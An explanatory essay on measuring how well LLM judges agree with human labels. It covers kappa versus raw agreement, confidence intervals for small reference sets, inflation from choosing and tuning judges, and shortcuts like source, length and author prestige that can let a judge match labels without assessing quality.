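Kappa is about 2A − 1, where A is the agreement rate, only if the better answer changes slots from pair to pair. RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing judges, lists the better answer first in every pair. With a single expected label, chance agreement (p_e) equals observed agreement (p_o), and kappa is zero for any judge that makes even one mistake. Norman and colleagues therefore expected kappas near zero on RewardBench, but they also assigned the slots at random and got kappas between 0.62 and 0.90. Claude Opus 4.6 had an agreement rate of 94.3%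 and a kappa of 0.88, about what 2A − 1 gives.

Norman and colleagues found a much larger gap on MT-Bench, the chatbot comparisons collected by Zheng and colleagues. Judges with agreement rates near 85% had kappas of only about 0.48. Norman and colleagues attribute this to chance agreement, which they put at about one third for three labels (A, B and tie). But with that chance level, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. More likely, their agreement rate leaves out pairs that people called ties, while their kappa seems to include them. At the same chance level, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement on about 65% of all pairs, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. If so, most of the gap would come from how ties are treated rather than from chance agreement.

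### 102 matches out of 105, and a kappa of zero

Kappa can be very low when nearly all cases have the same label. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked language models to write code for predicting risks, such as whether someone will report a child to a welfare hotline again. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, checked several features of each response, including whether the explanation accurately described the code. One of the researchers labelled 105 responses by hand for comparison.

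| | Judge: faithful | Judge: not faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher: faithful | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| Researcher: not faithful | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 105 | 0 | 105 |

The judge agreed with the researcher in 102 of 105 cases, or 97.1%. But it had called every explanation faithful and missed all three inaccurate ones. The chance level is

p_e = (102/105 × 105/105) + (3/105 × 0/105) = 0.971,

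which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. A program that printed "faithful" without reading anything would have done equally well.

Of two other features in the same sample, the one with less agreement had the higher kappa. The judge and researcher matched on 95 of 105 responses when deciding whether the explanation acknowledged a particular statistical problem, with a kappa of 0.53. They matched on only 92 when classifying how firmly the response claimed to predict the right quantity, but kappa was 0.76. These figures imply chance agreement of about 80% for the first feature and 49% for the second, so the 92 matches were harder to get by luck.

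A kappa of zero doesn't prove that the judge can't recognise an inaccurate explanation, because the sample contained only three. Kappa would have been 0.49 if the judge had caught one of them and 0.80 if it had caught two. Zhang and Coston picked a second sample of 45 responses to include hard cases. Agreement on the same feature was slightly lower there, at 43 of 45, but kappa was 0.65. They kept the judge after looking at the disagreements as well as the statistics.

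Because of this sensitivity, some researchers use other corrections when labels are very uneven. Zhao and colleagues report PABAK, which for two labels is twice the agreement minus one, and Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one label dominates. For the 105 explanations these come to 0.94 and 0.97. Both avoid kappa's sudden drop, but a judge that missed every error still scores nearly full marks. It is more useful to report raw agreement beside chance-corrected figures, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does, and better still to report each label separately. Here the judge recognised all 102 faithful explanations and none of the three unfaithful ones. In *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a score for each label alongside AC1, since some of the behaviours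 they look for are rare.

Kappa can be well below the agreement rate even when labels are balanced. With two ratings used equally often, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 to show what happens when one rating dominates. But if that study used two ratings, its kappa is about what balanced labels would give.

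### Why the figures are not interchangeable

The checks by Wettig, Peng and Gupta and their colleagues used pairwise agreement, agreement on a scale from 1 to 5, and a rank correlation. Suppose annotators grade three high texts 5, 4 and 4, and three low texts 3, 2 and 2. A harsh judge grades every text one point lower. An erratic judge matches the annotators on every text except one of the 4s, which it grades 1.

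| | Pairwise agreement | Exact agreement | Kappa on the grades | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh judge | 100% | 0% | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Erratic judge | 67% | 83% | 0.79 | 0.54 |

The harsh judge scores better on pairwise agreement and correlation, and the erratic one on exact agreement and kappa. Which judge to prefer depends on the use. The harsh judge would work well for picking the best tenth of a corpus but badly for keeping every text graded 4 or higher.

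No formula converts one of these columns into another, because each depends on different information. Pairwise agreement between groups uses only the order of items on opposite sides of the boundary, Spearman's correlation uses the whole order, and exact agreement uses the grades themselves. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) therefore used two tests to compare 54 models with people who graded the accuracy of answers. 36 models passed the first, which required a correlation of at least 0.80, and 27 of those also passed the second, with kappas in or above the range typical of the human graders.

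Real judges show the same divergence. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' research ability, compares the pass or fail verdicts of a DeepSeek and a Qwen model on 9,874 checklist items. Both passed 8,043 items and both failed 1,116. Qwen passed 648 that DeepSeek failed, and DeepSeek passed 67 that Qwen failed. They agreed on 92.8% of items, with a kappa of 0.72. On a subset of 20 tasks, their rankings of the agents correlated at 0.96. Qwen was more lenient, but leniency towards all agents alike hardly changes their order. Brocai and Becker cite earlier evidence that judges with much lower percentage agreement ranked systems almost exactly as people did.

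### What "substantial" and "almost perfect" mean here

Researchers often describe kappa values using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On this scale, agreement is moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80, and almost perfect above 0.80. Others use a cut-off. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a customary minimum for strong agreement and notes that many texts set the minimum at 0.80.

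These labels are too generous for clear-cut pairs. With balanced slots, agreement becomes "substantial" at about 80.5%, when the judge still gets nearly one obvious pair in five wrong. It becomes "almost perfect" at about 90.5%, or 152 wrong choices out of 1,600. GPT-3.5's 91.9% on facts and trivia, a kappa of 0.84, would count as "almost perfect" even though the model chose the wrong text in 130 pairs that the curators had selected for being easy.

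When a label is rare, the verbal grades for kappa can be too harsh or unstable. The kappa of zero for the 105 explanations counts as "slight", but one more correct answer from the judge would have raised it to "moderate", and two more to the top of "substantial". The grades also hide variation between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerns chatbot replies to users with signs of psychosis, reports "substantial" agreement with the human consensus for Gemini (kappa 0.75) and "moderate" agreement for Kimi (0.56). On single criteria, kappa ranged from 0.34 for Kimi to 1.00 for Gemini.

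## How uncertain an agreement rate from a few dozen texts is

GPT-3.5's 97.6% agreement rate on writing style comes from one set of 80 documents. If Wettig and colleagues had picked 80 others from the same kinds of source, the rate would have been somewhat higher or lower. The likely size of that difference depends mainly on the number of documents rather than the number of pairs, which was 1,600.

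### One document takes part in forty pairs

If the judge ranks one spam message above all 40 strong documents, it gets 40 pairs wrong, which lowers the agreement rate by 40/1,600, or 2.5 percentage points.

An agreement rate of 97.6% means the judge got about 38 pairs wrong. All 38 errors could come from one weak document that the judge rated above 38 of the 40 strong ones. Six weak documents, each rated above the same six strong ones, would produce a similar total of 36. The rate depends more heavily on a single document in the first case. Without that document the judge would have scored 100%, and with a second one like it, about 95%.

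Radiologists had the same problem when they measured how well a reader of scans tells diseased patients from healthy ones. They too compared every case in one group with every case in the other. Hanley and McNeil (1982) pointed out in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that these comparisons are not all independent, and gave a standard error that accounts for this. The standard error is the typical amount by which a figure would vary if researchers repeated the study with new cases of the same kind.

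### The standard error, worked both ways

If the 1,600 pairs were independent, the standard error of an agreement rate A would be

SE = √(A(1 − A) / 1,600) = √(0.976 × 0.024 / 1,600) = 0.0038,

or about 0.4 percentage points. With m strong and n weak texts, the formula used by Hanley and McNeil is

SE = √([A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)).

Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen strong texts both beat the same weak text, and Q₂ is the probability that one strong text beats two weak ones. If the pairs were independent, both would equal A² and the formula would reduce to the simple one. But they are usually larger, because a strong text that beats one weak text will probably beat another.

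Researchers who have the judge's individual choices can count Q₁ and Q₂ directly. For readers who know only the rate, Hanley and McNeil suggest Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). These expressions assume a particular distribution of scores, but other distributions they tried gave similar standard errors. For writing style, A² is 0.9526, Q₁ is 0.9531 and Q₂ is 0.9641, so

SE = √((0.0234 + 39 × 0.0005 + 39 × 0.0116) / 1,600) = 0.0176.

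This standard error is about 1.8 points, more than four times the first figure. A sample of only about 76 independent pairs would give the same standard error. The full set of pairs is still worth judging, because using each document in just one pair would leave 40 pairs and a standard error of 2.4 points. Halving the 1.8-point error would take four times as many documents.

To turn a standard error into a 95% confidence interval, researchers usually go 1.96 standard errors up and down. A method for such intervals should capture the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. Here it gives 94.1% to 101.1%, which is impossible at the top. Near 100%, the rate has much more room to fall than to rise, so the interval should be lopsided. One solution is to calculate it on the logit scale, which has no upper limit:

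ln(A/(1 − A)) ± 1.96 × SE/(A(1 − A)) = 3.71 ± 1.96 × 0.75.

The limits are 2.23 and 5.18, which the Bradley-Terry model's function σ converts back into rates of 90.3% and 99.4%. The table shows the same calculation for all four criteria, assuming 40 documents a side.

| Criterion | Agreement rate | Standard error if pairs were independent | Hanley-McNeil standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
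| Writing style | 97.6% | 0.4 points | 1.8 points | 90.3% to 99.4% |
| Facts and trivia | 91.9% | 0.7 points | 3.2 points | 82.9% to 96.4% |
| Educational value | 98.2% | 0.3 points | 1.5 points | 91.0% to 99.7% |
| Required expertise | 98.5% | 0.3 points | 1.4 points | 91.2% to 99.8% |

Simulations support using the logit scale. In *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve*, Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014) generated data with known true values and counted how often each type of interval contained them. With 20 cases in each group and a true value of 0.9, the ordinary symmetric intervals contained it only 88% or 89% of the time, while logit intervals reached at least the intended 95%. But the simulations covered true values only up to about 0.9, so the intervals in the table are approximate.

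The table also relies on the shortcut for Q₁ and Q₂. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with DeLong's method, which uses the raw scores, on forty sets of molecules that a program had ranked. The two standard errors matched closely, and differed most where one group had only eight or sixteen members. For GPT-3.5, though, the raw choices could matter, because DeLong's method would give a standard error of about 2.4 points if one document caused all 38 errors and about 1.2 points in the case of six documents against six. Researchers could settle this by publishing how many pairs each text lost.

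Having the judge rate more of the target corpus does not reduce this uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows this for the related problem of estimating the share of correct answers from a judge's verdicts, corrected for its known errors. In that problem, once the judge has rated a huge number of answers, the length of the interval depends only on how many answers people have labelled.

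### Is GPT-3.5 really worse on facts and trivia?

GPT-3.5 scored 5.7 points lower on facts and trivia than on writing style. To see whether chance could explain the gap, we need the standard error of a difference. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the general rule. The variance of the difference, which is its squared standard error, is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. The covariance matters when both rates come from the same cases. Wettig and colleagues picked separate documents for each criterion, so we can take it to be about zero:

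SE = √(1.76² + 3.24²) = 3.7 points.

The 95% interval for the gap runs from −1.5 to 12.9 points, so the data are compatible with no difference. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of only 0.8 points and make the gap seem certain.

The other two criteria also scored higher than facts and trivia, which adds some evidence. The three higher rates average 98.1%, and the gap between that average and the facts and trivia rate is 1.8 standard errors, still below the usual threshold of 1.96. Picking out the lowest of four results after seeing them also makes a large gap more likely by chance. For this reason, *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, adjusts for every comparison researchers could have made, including those they don't report. The fact-filled Pixar summaries may well have made the criterion harder, but these rates don't show that they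 did.

### Eighty documents from eleven kinds of source

The calculations so far treat the documents on each side as independent draws. But texts from the same source resemble each other, and the published list for writing style contains only six kinds of strong source and five kinds of weak source. If GPT-3.5 preferred every Yelp review to every Supreme Court ruling, perhaps because of a bias against legal prose, that one mistaken preference would produce 30 of the 38 wrong pairs with ten reviews and three rulings.

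This matters when researchers want to draw conclusions about new sources. A new set with different Yelp reviews and rulings would show the same fault and give a similar rate, but one with forum posts and news reports might give quite a different rate. A web corpus contains many kinds of text that the curators didn't include. For conclusions about those sources, the relevant sample size is closer to eleven than to eighty.

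Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, 1 + ρ(k − 1), where k is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, applies it to repeated answers from the same model. The writing-style list has about seven documents per source. If ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be about 2.8. The documents would then carry as much information as 28 independent ones, and the standard error would rise from 1.8 to about 3 points. The 0.3 is only an example, since nobody has published the choices needed to estimate ρ.

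Medical researchers have the same problem when several cases come from one patient. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* uses the Hanley-McNeil formula to estimate standard errors for studies that didn't report them, and warns that the formula may understate the uncertainty when a patient contributes several lesions.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for benchmark questions that come in groups. The calculation multiplies the deviations from the overall mean for every two items in the same group, then adds up the products. A group counts as a single observation if all its items succeed or fail together, and the standard error is the ordinary one if results within groups are unrelated.

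This correction needs many groups. *GYROval* cites a customary minimum of about 50, and notes that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time raises them 8% to 12% of the time. With five or six sources on each side, a table of the agreement rate for every combination of strong and weak source is more informative. For writing style, that table has 30 cells, and a preference for Yelp reviews over court rulings would be obvious in one of them.

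### Resampling by text and by source

Researchers who have the judge's choices can also estimate the uncertainty with the bootstrap, by resampling the texts. A computer draws 40 strong documents at random from the original 40, putting each back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the weak documents, looks up the judge's choices for the resulting 1,600 pairs and calculates the agreement rate. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of these rates form the 95% interval.

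If one weak document caused all 38 errors, 36% of the resamples leave it out and score 100%. Another 37% contain it once, and about 8% contain it three times or more. The interval runs from roughly 93% to 100%. Resampling the 1,600 pairs individually would give a narrower interval, about 96.9% to 98.4%, because it would treat the errors as independent.

Resampling by source works the same way, except that the computer draws whole sources and keeps all their texts together. *evalci* does this for grouped benchmark questions. But with five weak sources, there are only 126 different combinations to draw, and none of them contains a kind of text the curators overlooked.

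The bootstrap is also unreliable in small samples. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every case. If the judge makes no mistakes on the reference set, every resample scores 100% and the interval has zero width.

Resampling texts also doesn't measure how much a judge's answers change when it scores the same text again. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own intervals for judges of code summaries, because each judge scored each summary only once. Some judges vary more than others. When Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same transcripts five times, Claude models, and Sonnet 4 in particular, almost never changed a score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably.

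An error bar may also cover only the variation between the judge's runs. Wettig and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.79 ± 0.01 for GPT-3.5's pairwise choices on ten ranked texts. The ± 0.01 is the standard deviation over three runs on the same ten texts. A rough interval that treats the texts as a random sample would range from about 0.5 to 0.9.

### A perfect score on twenty documents

The usual standard error is unreliable when a score is perfect or nearly perfect, which is common with a small reference set. If a judge matches the expected label on all of 20 documents, A(1 − A) is zero and so is the standard error, which wrongly implies that the result is certain. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this on a 20-question test of tool use, where some error bars have zero width and others extend beyond 100%. The CLT is the central limit theorem,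 which justifies the usual error bars when samples are large.

An exact interval uses the probability of getting the observed result. A judge with a true agreement rate of p matches the reference labels on all 20 documents with probability p²⁰. At a true rate of 90%, this happens 12% of the time, so a perfect score doesn't rule out a true rate of 90%. At 83.2%, the probability drops to 2.5%, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval. The exact 95% interval is therefore 83.2% to 100%.

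The rule of three gives a similar answer without a calculator. If no error occurs in n independent cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/n. For 20 documents, this means an error rate below 15%, or agreement above 85%. The 85% is slightly higher than 83.2% because the rule puts the whole 5% risk of being wrong at the lower end of agreement. Researchers would need 300 documents without a mistake to show this way that a judge errs less than 1% of the time.

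With 19 matches out of 20, the exact 95% interval is 75.1% to 99.9%, while the usual formula gives 85.4% to 104.6%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson's interval, which is 76.4% to 99.1% here, because exact intervals tend to be wider than necessary. They also recommend a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all true rates as equally likely. For 20 matches out of 20, the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both have a lower limit of 83.9%. In their simulations with 100 items, the usual 95% intervals were still too narrow and contained the true value 92.5% of the time.

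These results apply to the twenty documents that Peng and colleagues used to check GPT-4. Even if GPT-4 matched the annotators on all twenty for a criterion such as creativity, its true agreement rate on similar documents could be as low as 83%. If their reported rate of over 95% pools all 14 criteria, the 13 or fewer disagreements could all have come from one unusual document.

Treating pairs of texts as independent can make a perfect score look more certain than it is. Ten strong and ten weak texts form 100 pairs. If the judge gets them all right, the rule of three would give a lower limit of 97% agreement, but it doesn't apply because the pairs share texts. A cautious alternative is to count only ten pairs with no text in common, which gives an exact lower limit of 69%. With 40 strong and 40 weak texts, the same method gives 91%.

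*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), a study of AI agents in simulated governments, counts whole runs rather than segments when calculating exact confidence intervals, because segments of the same run depend on each other. When 7 of 8 runs showed one kind of failure, the interval for the failure rate was 47.3% to 99.7%.

A sample of 100 can also be too small if one label is rare. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), an LLM checked responses for a type of answer that makes up about a tenth of all responses. It agreed with one of the human raters on 95 of 100 randomly chosen responses, but the interval for kappa ran from 0.39 to 0.93 because each had found only about ten positive cases. The researchers had anticipated this and added responses that were likely to be positive, for a total of 200. The interval for the larger set was narrower, from 0.83 to 0.96, but kappa on that set describes a mix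 of cases that doesn't occur naturally.

### A correlation of 0.86, and the best of eleven judges

Gupta and colleagues compared judges by their rank correlation with human scores on 40 transcripts. Like an agreement rate near 100%, a high correlation needs a lopsided interval. Fisher's transformation provides one, here in a version adapted to rank correlations:

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), SE of z = √((1 + ρ²/2)/(n − 3)).

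For Claude Opus 4.1, with ρ = 0.86 and n = 40, z is 1.29 and its standard error is 0.19. Converting the limits on z back to ρ gives an interval of about 0.72 to 0.93. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with ρ = 0.75, the interval is 0.54 to 0.87. Both intervals are approximate, partly because the researchers deliberately chose transcripts from across the range of scores. The intervals' overlap does not settle which judge is better, because both judges scored the same transcripts and tended to agree with each other. A proper test would have to account for that covariance.

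Opus 4.1 was also the best of 11 candidates, and the best result in a group usually benefits from luck. Suppose all 11 judges had a true correlation of 0.80 and were tested on 40 transcripts. If their chance errors were independent, we would expect the highest measured correlation to be about 0.88. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, which is plausible for judges reading the same transcripts, it would be about 0.86. We would expect the winner to score closer to 0.80 on a new set of transcripts.

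The published scores don't fit that example very well, because the runner-up should then have scored about 0.85, not 0.75. Opus 4.1 was probably the better judge under these instructions, but its score of 0.86 is probably still somewhat too high.

The effect is stronger when researchers compare many combinations of models and prompts on very few items. Arawjo describes a developer who chooses from 8 models and 5 prompts on a set of 30. If each of the 40 combinations has a true agreement rate of 90% and their errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one gets all 30 items right. Testing every combination on the same items would lower that probability, but the developer would still tend to pick one whose score on this set was inflated by luck.

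### Tuning on the reference set

Rewriting a prompt until the judge does well on the reference set is another form of selection. Some changes make the judge better in general, while others only correct its answers on those texts, and the agreement rate on the same set can't distinguish between them. Machine-learning researchers therefore keep a test set that they don't use during development. According to Arawjo, tools for building LLM judges rarely separate test data from development data.

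Wettig and colleagues contradict themselves about whether they used these documents to refine the prompt. In their appendix they write, "we do not use these data points for prompt refinement", but their caption for the table that lists the documents reads, "We use this data for prompt tuning and validating model performance." The appendix is probably right. In it they describe adjusting the wording on a few examples from SlimPajama, and they recommend that future work first build a good dataset for refining prompts, which would be odd advice if they had just used one. Nor does the low rate for facts and trivia suggest that they kept rewriting the prompt until the errors disappeared. But if the caption is right, all four rates are too favourable by an unknown amount.

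Gupta and colleagues labelled their 40 transcripts only after they had finished the judge's instructions, so they could not have adjusted the instructions to those labels. But they had tailored their earlier revisions to the two models that then came first and second, which makes the comparison with the other judges unfair. The team acknowledges that OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, might have done better if they had spent as much time on its mistakes. The tailoring doesn't invalidate the 0.86 for Opus 4.1 with its tailored instructions, which is the combination they went on to use.

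A judge can also come to agree more with the person who writes its prompt than with other raters. In *The As-If Machine*, two raters agreed on coding rules, and one of them turned the rules into instructions for the LLM. On the 200 responses, the LLM's kappa was 0.91 with that rater and 0.80 with the other. On the 100 randomly chosen responses, the gap was much smaller, at 0.71 against 0.66, so the evidence is only suggestive. But the same risk exists whenever the people who write the prompt also supply the expected labels.

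Researchers have to divide the texts, not the pairs, to keep tuning and testing separate. If they split the 1,600 pairs at random, nearly every text would appear in both halves, and adjusting the prompt to one odd spam message would also raise its test score. Dividing the texts into two sets, each with 20 strong and 20 weak texts, avoids this but leaves only 400 pairs for the test. At 97.6% agreement, the standard error would then be 2.5 points and the interval about 83% to 99.7%. Tuning on other texts from the target corpus, as Wettig and colleagues say they did, leaves the whole reference set for the test.

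## Choosing sources and ruling out shortcuts

A judge may agree with the curators for the wrong reason, and even a narrow confidence interval can't rule that out. In the writing-style set that Wettig and colleagues built, the strong texts include novels, speeches and featured Wikipedia articles, while the weak ones are reviews, spam and tables. The two groups differ in style, but also in spelling, length, subject and fame, and a judge could use any of these differences to pick the expected text.

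### Rules that match the labels without judging style

A program that checks only whether an editor reviewed a text before publication might match every expected label in the set. It would choose the novel over the spam message and the court ruling over the Yelp review. But it would also rank a dull annual report above a beautiful private letter. Another program might count misspellings and choose the text with fewer.

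We can calculate how well such a rule would do. Suppose a share h of the strong texts and a share l of the weak texts have some feature. The rule prefers a text with the feature and tosses a coin if both texts have it or neither does. Its expected agreement rate is then

A = h(1 − l) + ½[hl + (1 − h)(1 − l)] = (1 + h − l)/2.

The table applies this to the published source list for writing style, which names 40 strong and 38 weak documents.

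| Feature the rule prefers | Strong texts with it | Weak texts with it | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction or Shakespeare | 12 of 40 | 0 of 38 | 65% |
| Fiction, Shakespeare or a famous speech | 18 of 40 | 0 of 38 | 73% |
| No misspellings | 40 of 40 | 10 of 38 | 87% |
| Edited before publication | 40 of 40 | 0 of 38 | 100% |

The last two rows are guesses. They assume that every review and spam message contains a misspelling, that the tables and lists contain none, and that no weak text had an editor.

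If a judge of style and the rule of picking the edited text both match every label in the reference set, no statistic calculated from those pairs can tell them apart. They would differ only on pairs where the less edited text is better written, such as a moving but misspelled letter against a clean but lifeless press release. If the edited text is better written in 70% of pairs from the target corpus, the rule's agreement rate would fall from 100% on the reference set to 70% on the corpus, and the check on the reference set would not reveal the drop. This problem is called confounding. Source and quality vary together in the reference set, so an effect of one looks like an effect of the other.

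### A quality filter that recognised sources

Developers of language models once used a text's source as a stand-in for its quality. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) shows how far the two can diverge. The researchers rebuilt the filter that OpenAI had used to select web pages for GPT-3, a simple classifier based on words and short sequences of words. They trained it to distinguish books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit from a random sample of the web, with about 240 million words on each side.

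The classifier assigned 91.7% of the test material to the correct side, but that figure is for single texts and isn't directly comparable with an agreement rate on pairs. If its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, and it errs equally often in each, it would rank about 97.5% of mixed pairs correctly. GPT-3.5 reached 97.6% on writing style. This shows that a method with no grasp of meaning can separate contrasting sources about that well, but the texts were different, so it doesn't suggest that GPT-3.5 was merely counting words.

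Gururangan and colleagues then compared the filter with three other standards of quality. They used it to score 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored below nonfiction that had won one, and even below fan fiction.

The third comparison used 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on which question the student answered. Essays about whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored 67 percentage points above essays on the baseline question. The filter's scores for essays with high and low marks differed by about 7 points, which was not statistically significant.

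The filter's scores also varied with traits that nobody had chosen as criteria. Among 10,000 opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. Schools in urban areas and in places with expensive homes and many graduates scored higher on average, although the measured characteristics explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

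*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that such filters still reliably improve the models trained on the text they select. The improvement comes partly from removing bad pages, not from selecting text closer to the high-quality examples. A judge that relies on a shortcut might likewise help with training even if it assesses the criterion poorly.

### What varied sources can fix

Wettig and colleagues took their strong examples of writing style from six kinds of source, none of which supplied more than 11 documents. This variety makes it harder for a judge to score well by recognising a single genre. A judge that only recognised fiction would reach about 65%, far below the observed rate.

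Variety doesn't help against a feature that all the strong sources share. Adding newspaper editorials or prize-winning essays would make the strong group more varied, but these texts have also had editors. To weaken the editing shortcut, curators need unedited strong texts and edited weak ones, such as an excellent amateur blog post and a clumsy published novel. If a quarter of the texts on each side were such exceptions, h would be 0.75 and l would be 0.25, and the editing rule would reach only 75%. A judge with 97% agreement would then clearly be using something else as well.

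Readers are more likely to disagree about exceptions, such as a clumsy novel, than about typical cases, such as spam. But curators who include only the most obvious cases tend to pick the most typical ones, where the confounding is strongest.

### Wikipedia on both sides

The set partly controls for source, because Wikipedia articles are among both the strong and the weak examples for two criteria. For facts and trivia, the strong examples include 21 Wikipedia articles on niche subjects, and the weak ones include 15 Wikipedia summaries of Pixar films. A rule that always preferred Wikipedia would reach only 57.5% accuracy on this criterion. For educational value, the strong examples include five Wikipedia articles on high-level subjects, and the weak ones include ten on niche subjects, so the same rule would do slightly worse than a coin toss.

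Facts and trivia had the lowest agreement rate of the four criteria. GPT-3.5 may have done worse because it could no longer rely on the source, but educational value has the same control and reached 98.2% agreement. The fact-filled Pixar summaries or chance could also explain the gap.

The conjecture remains possible because the two criteria differ in how many of the 1,600 pairs compare two Wikipedia articles, with 315 for facts and trivia but only 50 for educational value. If all of GPT-3.5's roughly 130 errors on facts and trivia fell within those 315 pairs, it chose correctly in just 59% of them and in all of the rest. For educational value, all 29 or so errors could have fallen within the 50 Wikipedia pairs, leaving 42% correct there. The overall accuracy of 98.2% therefore doesn't show whether the judge did very well on these pairs or worse than chance.

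### Shortcuts that surfaced in the target corpus

Wettig and colleagues found two probable shortcuts in the ratings of the whole corpus. Some documents rated highly for educational value were about schools and universities but didn't teach anything. They suggested that a better prompt or a stronger judge such as GPT-4 might fix this.

The reference set could hardly have exposed a judge that confused "about education" with "educational". Its weak examples for educational value are reality TV transcripts, fantasy novels, gossip and the like, which such a judge would still have rejected. Including a few school prospectuses or university press releases among the weak examples would have tested for this confusion.

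A separate test on personal and company web pages fits this explanation. When the team sampled 10% of the pages by educational value, they kept 16% of those about research and universities and 15% of those about students and schools. Some of these pages may well be educational, so the figures alone don't prove a shortcut. Sampling by writing style kept 14% of the pages about writing and books, which could reflect a similar confusion between a text's subject and its quality.

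The other probable shortcut was language. Among Wikipedia articles, the ratings favoured English, even though the prompt told GPT-3.5 to ignore the language of the texts. Wettig and colleagues treat this as a bias in the judge. It could also have come from the smaller model that rated the corpus, which had to extrapolate to other languages because GPT-3.5 had compared only English Wikipedia articles. The source list for the reference set mentions no texts in other languages, so the original check gave no evidence about whether GPT-3.5 favoured English.

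### Length and polish

Length is an easy shortcut for a judge because good texts are often longer. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, examined pairs of answers that people rated equal but where the judge preferred one. The judge chose the longer answer in 68.7% of these cases, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling the length of an answer to a medical question was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after accounting for the model that wrote the answer and its position in the prompt. This is weaker evidence of bias because longer medical answers may be more complete.

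*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two explanations with a pair of edits. One adds filler that doesn't improve the answer, and the other truncates the answer, which makes it worse. A judge that favors length alone would prefer the longer version in both cases. Claude preferred the complete answer to the truncated one 96% of the time but slightly marked down the padded one, which suggests that it was responding to content. Length bias therefore varies between judges, and researchers have to measure it for the one they use.

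GPT-3.5 could have used length as a shortcut on the writing-style set, because some of the weak documents are spam text messages, which are usually much shorter than a court ruling. Wettig and colleagues describe cutting both texts in a pair to the same length for the later comparisons on the corpus, but not for the reference set.

A polished style can mislead a judge in a similar way. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. They scored both versions with three classifiers that imitate an LLM judge rating educational value from 0 to 5. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. Depending on the classifier, roughly 5% to 7% of the pages crossed the usual threshold of 3 only after the rewrite.

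Part of this increase may be justified, since a clearer page can teach better and the rewriting model may have changed more than the format. But Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had people score 100 pages using the judge's own instructions, with three annotators per page. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the LLM judge's. The researchers had selected pages on which the rewrite made a large difference, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

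### Famous names and familiar texts

Judges also respond to what they are told about an author. *Prestige over merit* (2025) gave an LLM reviewer identical manuscripts with and without the authors' identities. Revealing the identities lowered the share of recommended rejections by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate, and authors from less prestigious institutions received lower quality scores. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an experiment in which judges most favoured texts labelled as written by an expert, followed by a human, a language model and an unknown author, in that order. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that a filename can also matter, though the effect was smaller and its direction unclear for human-written texts.

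Curators can remove names and titles, but a judge may recognise a famous text without them. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small model, correctly named the author of 33% of the literary excerpts in one collection. Larger judges probably recognise more.

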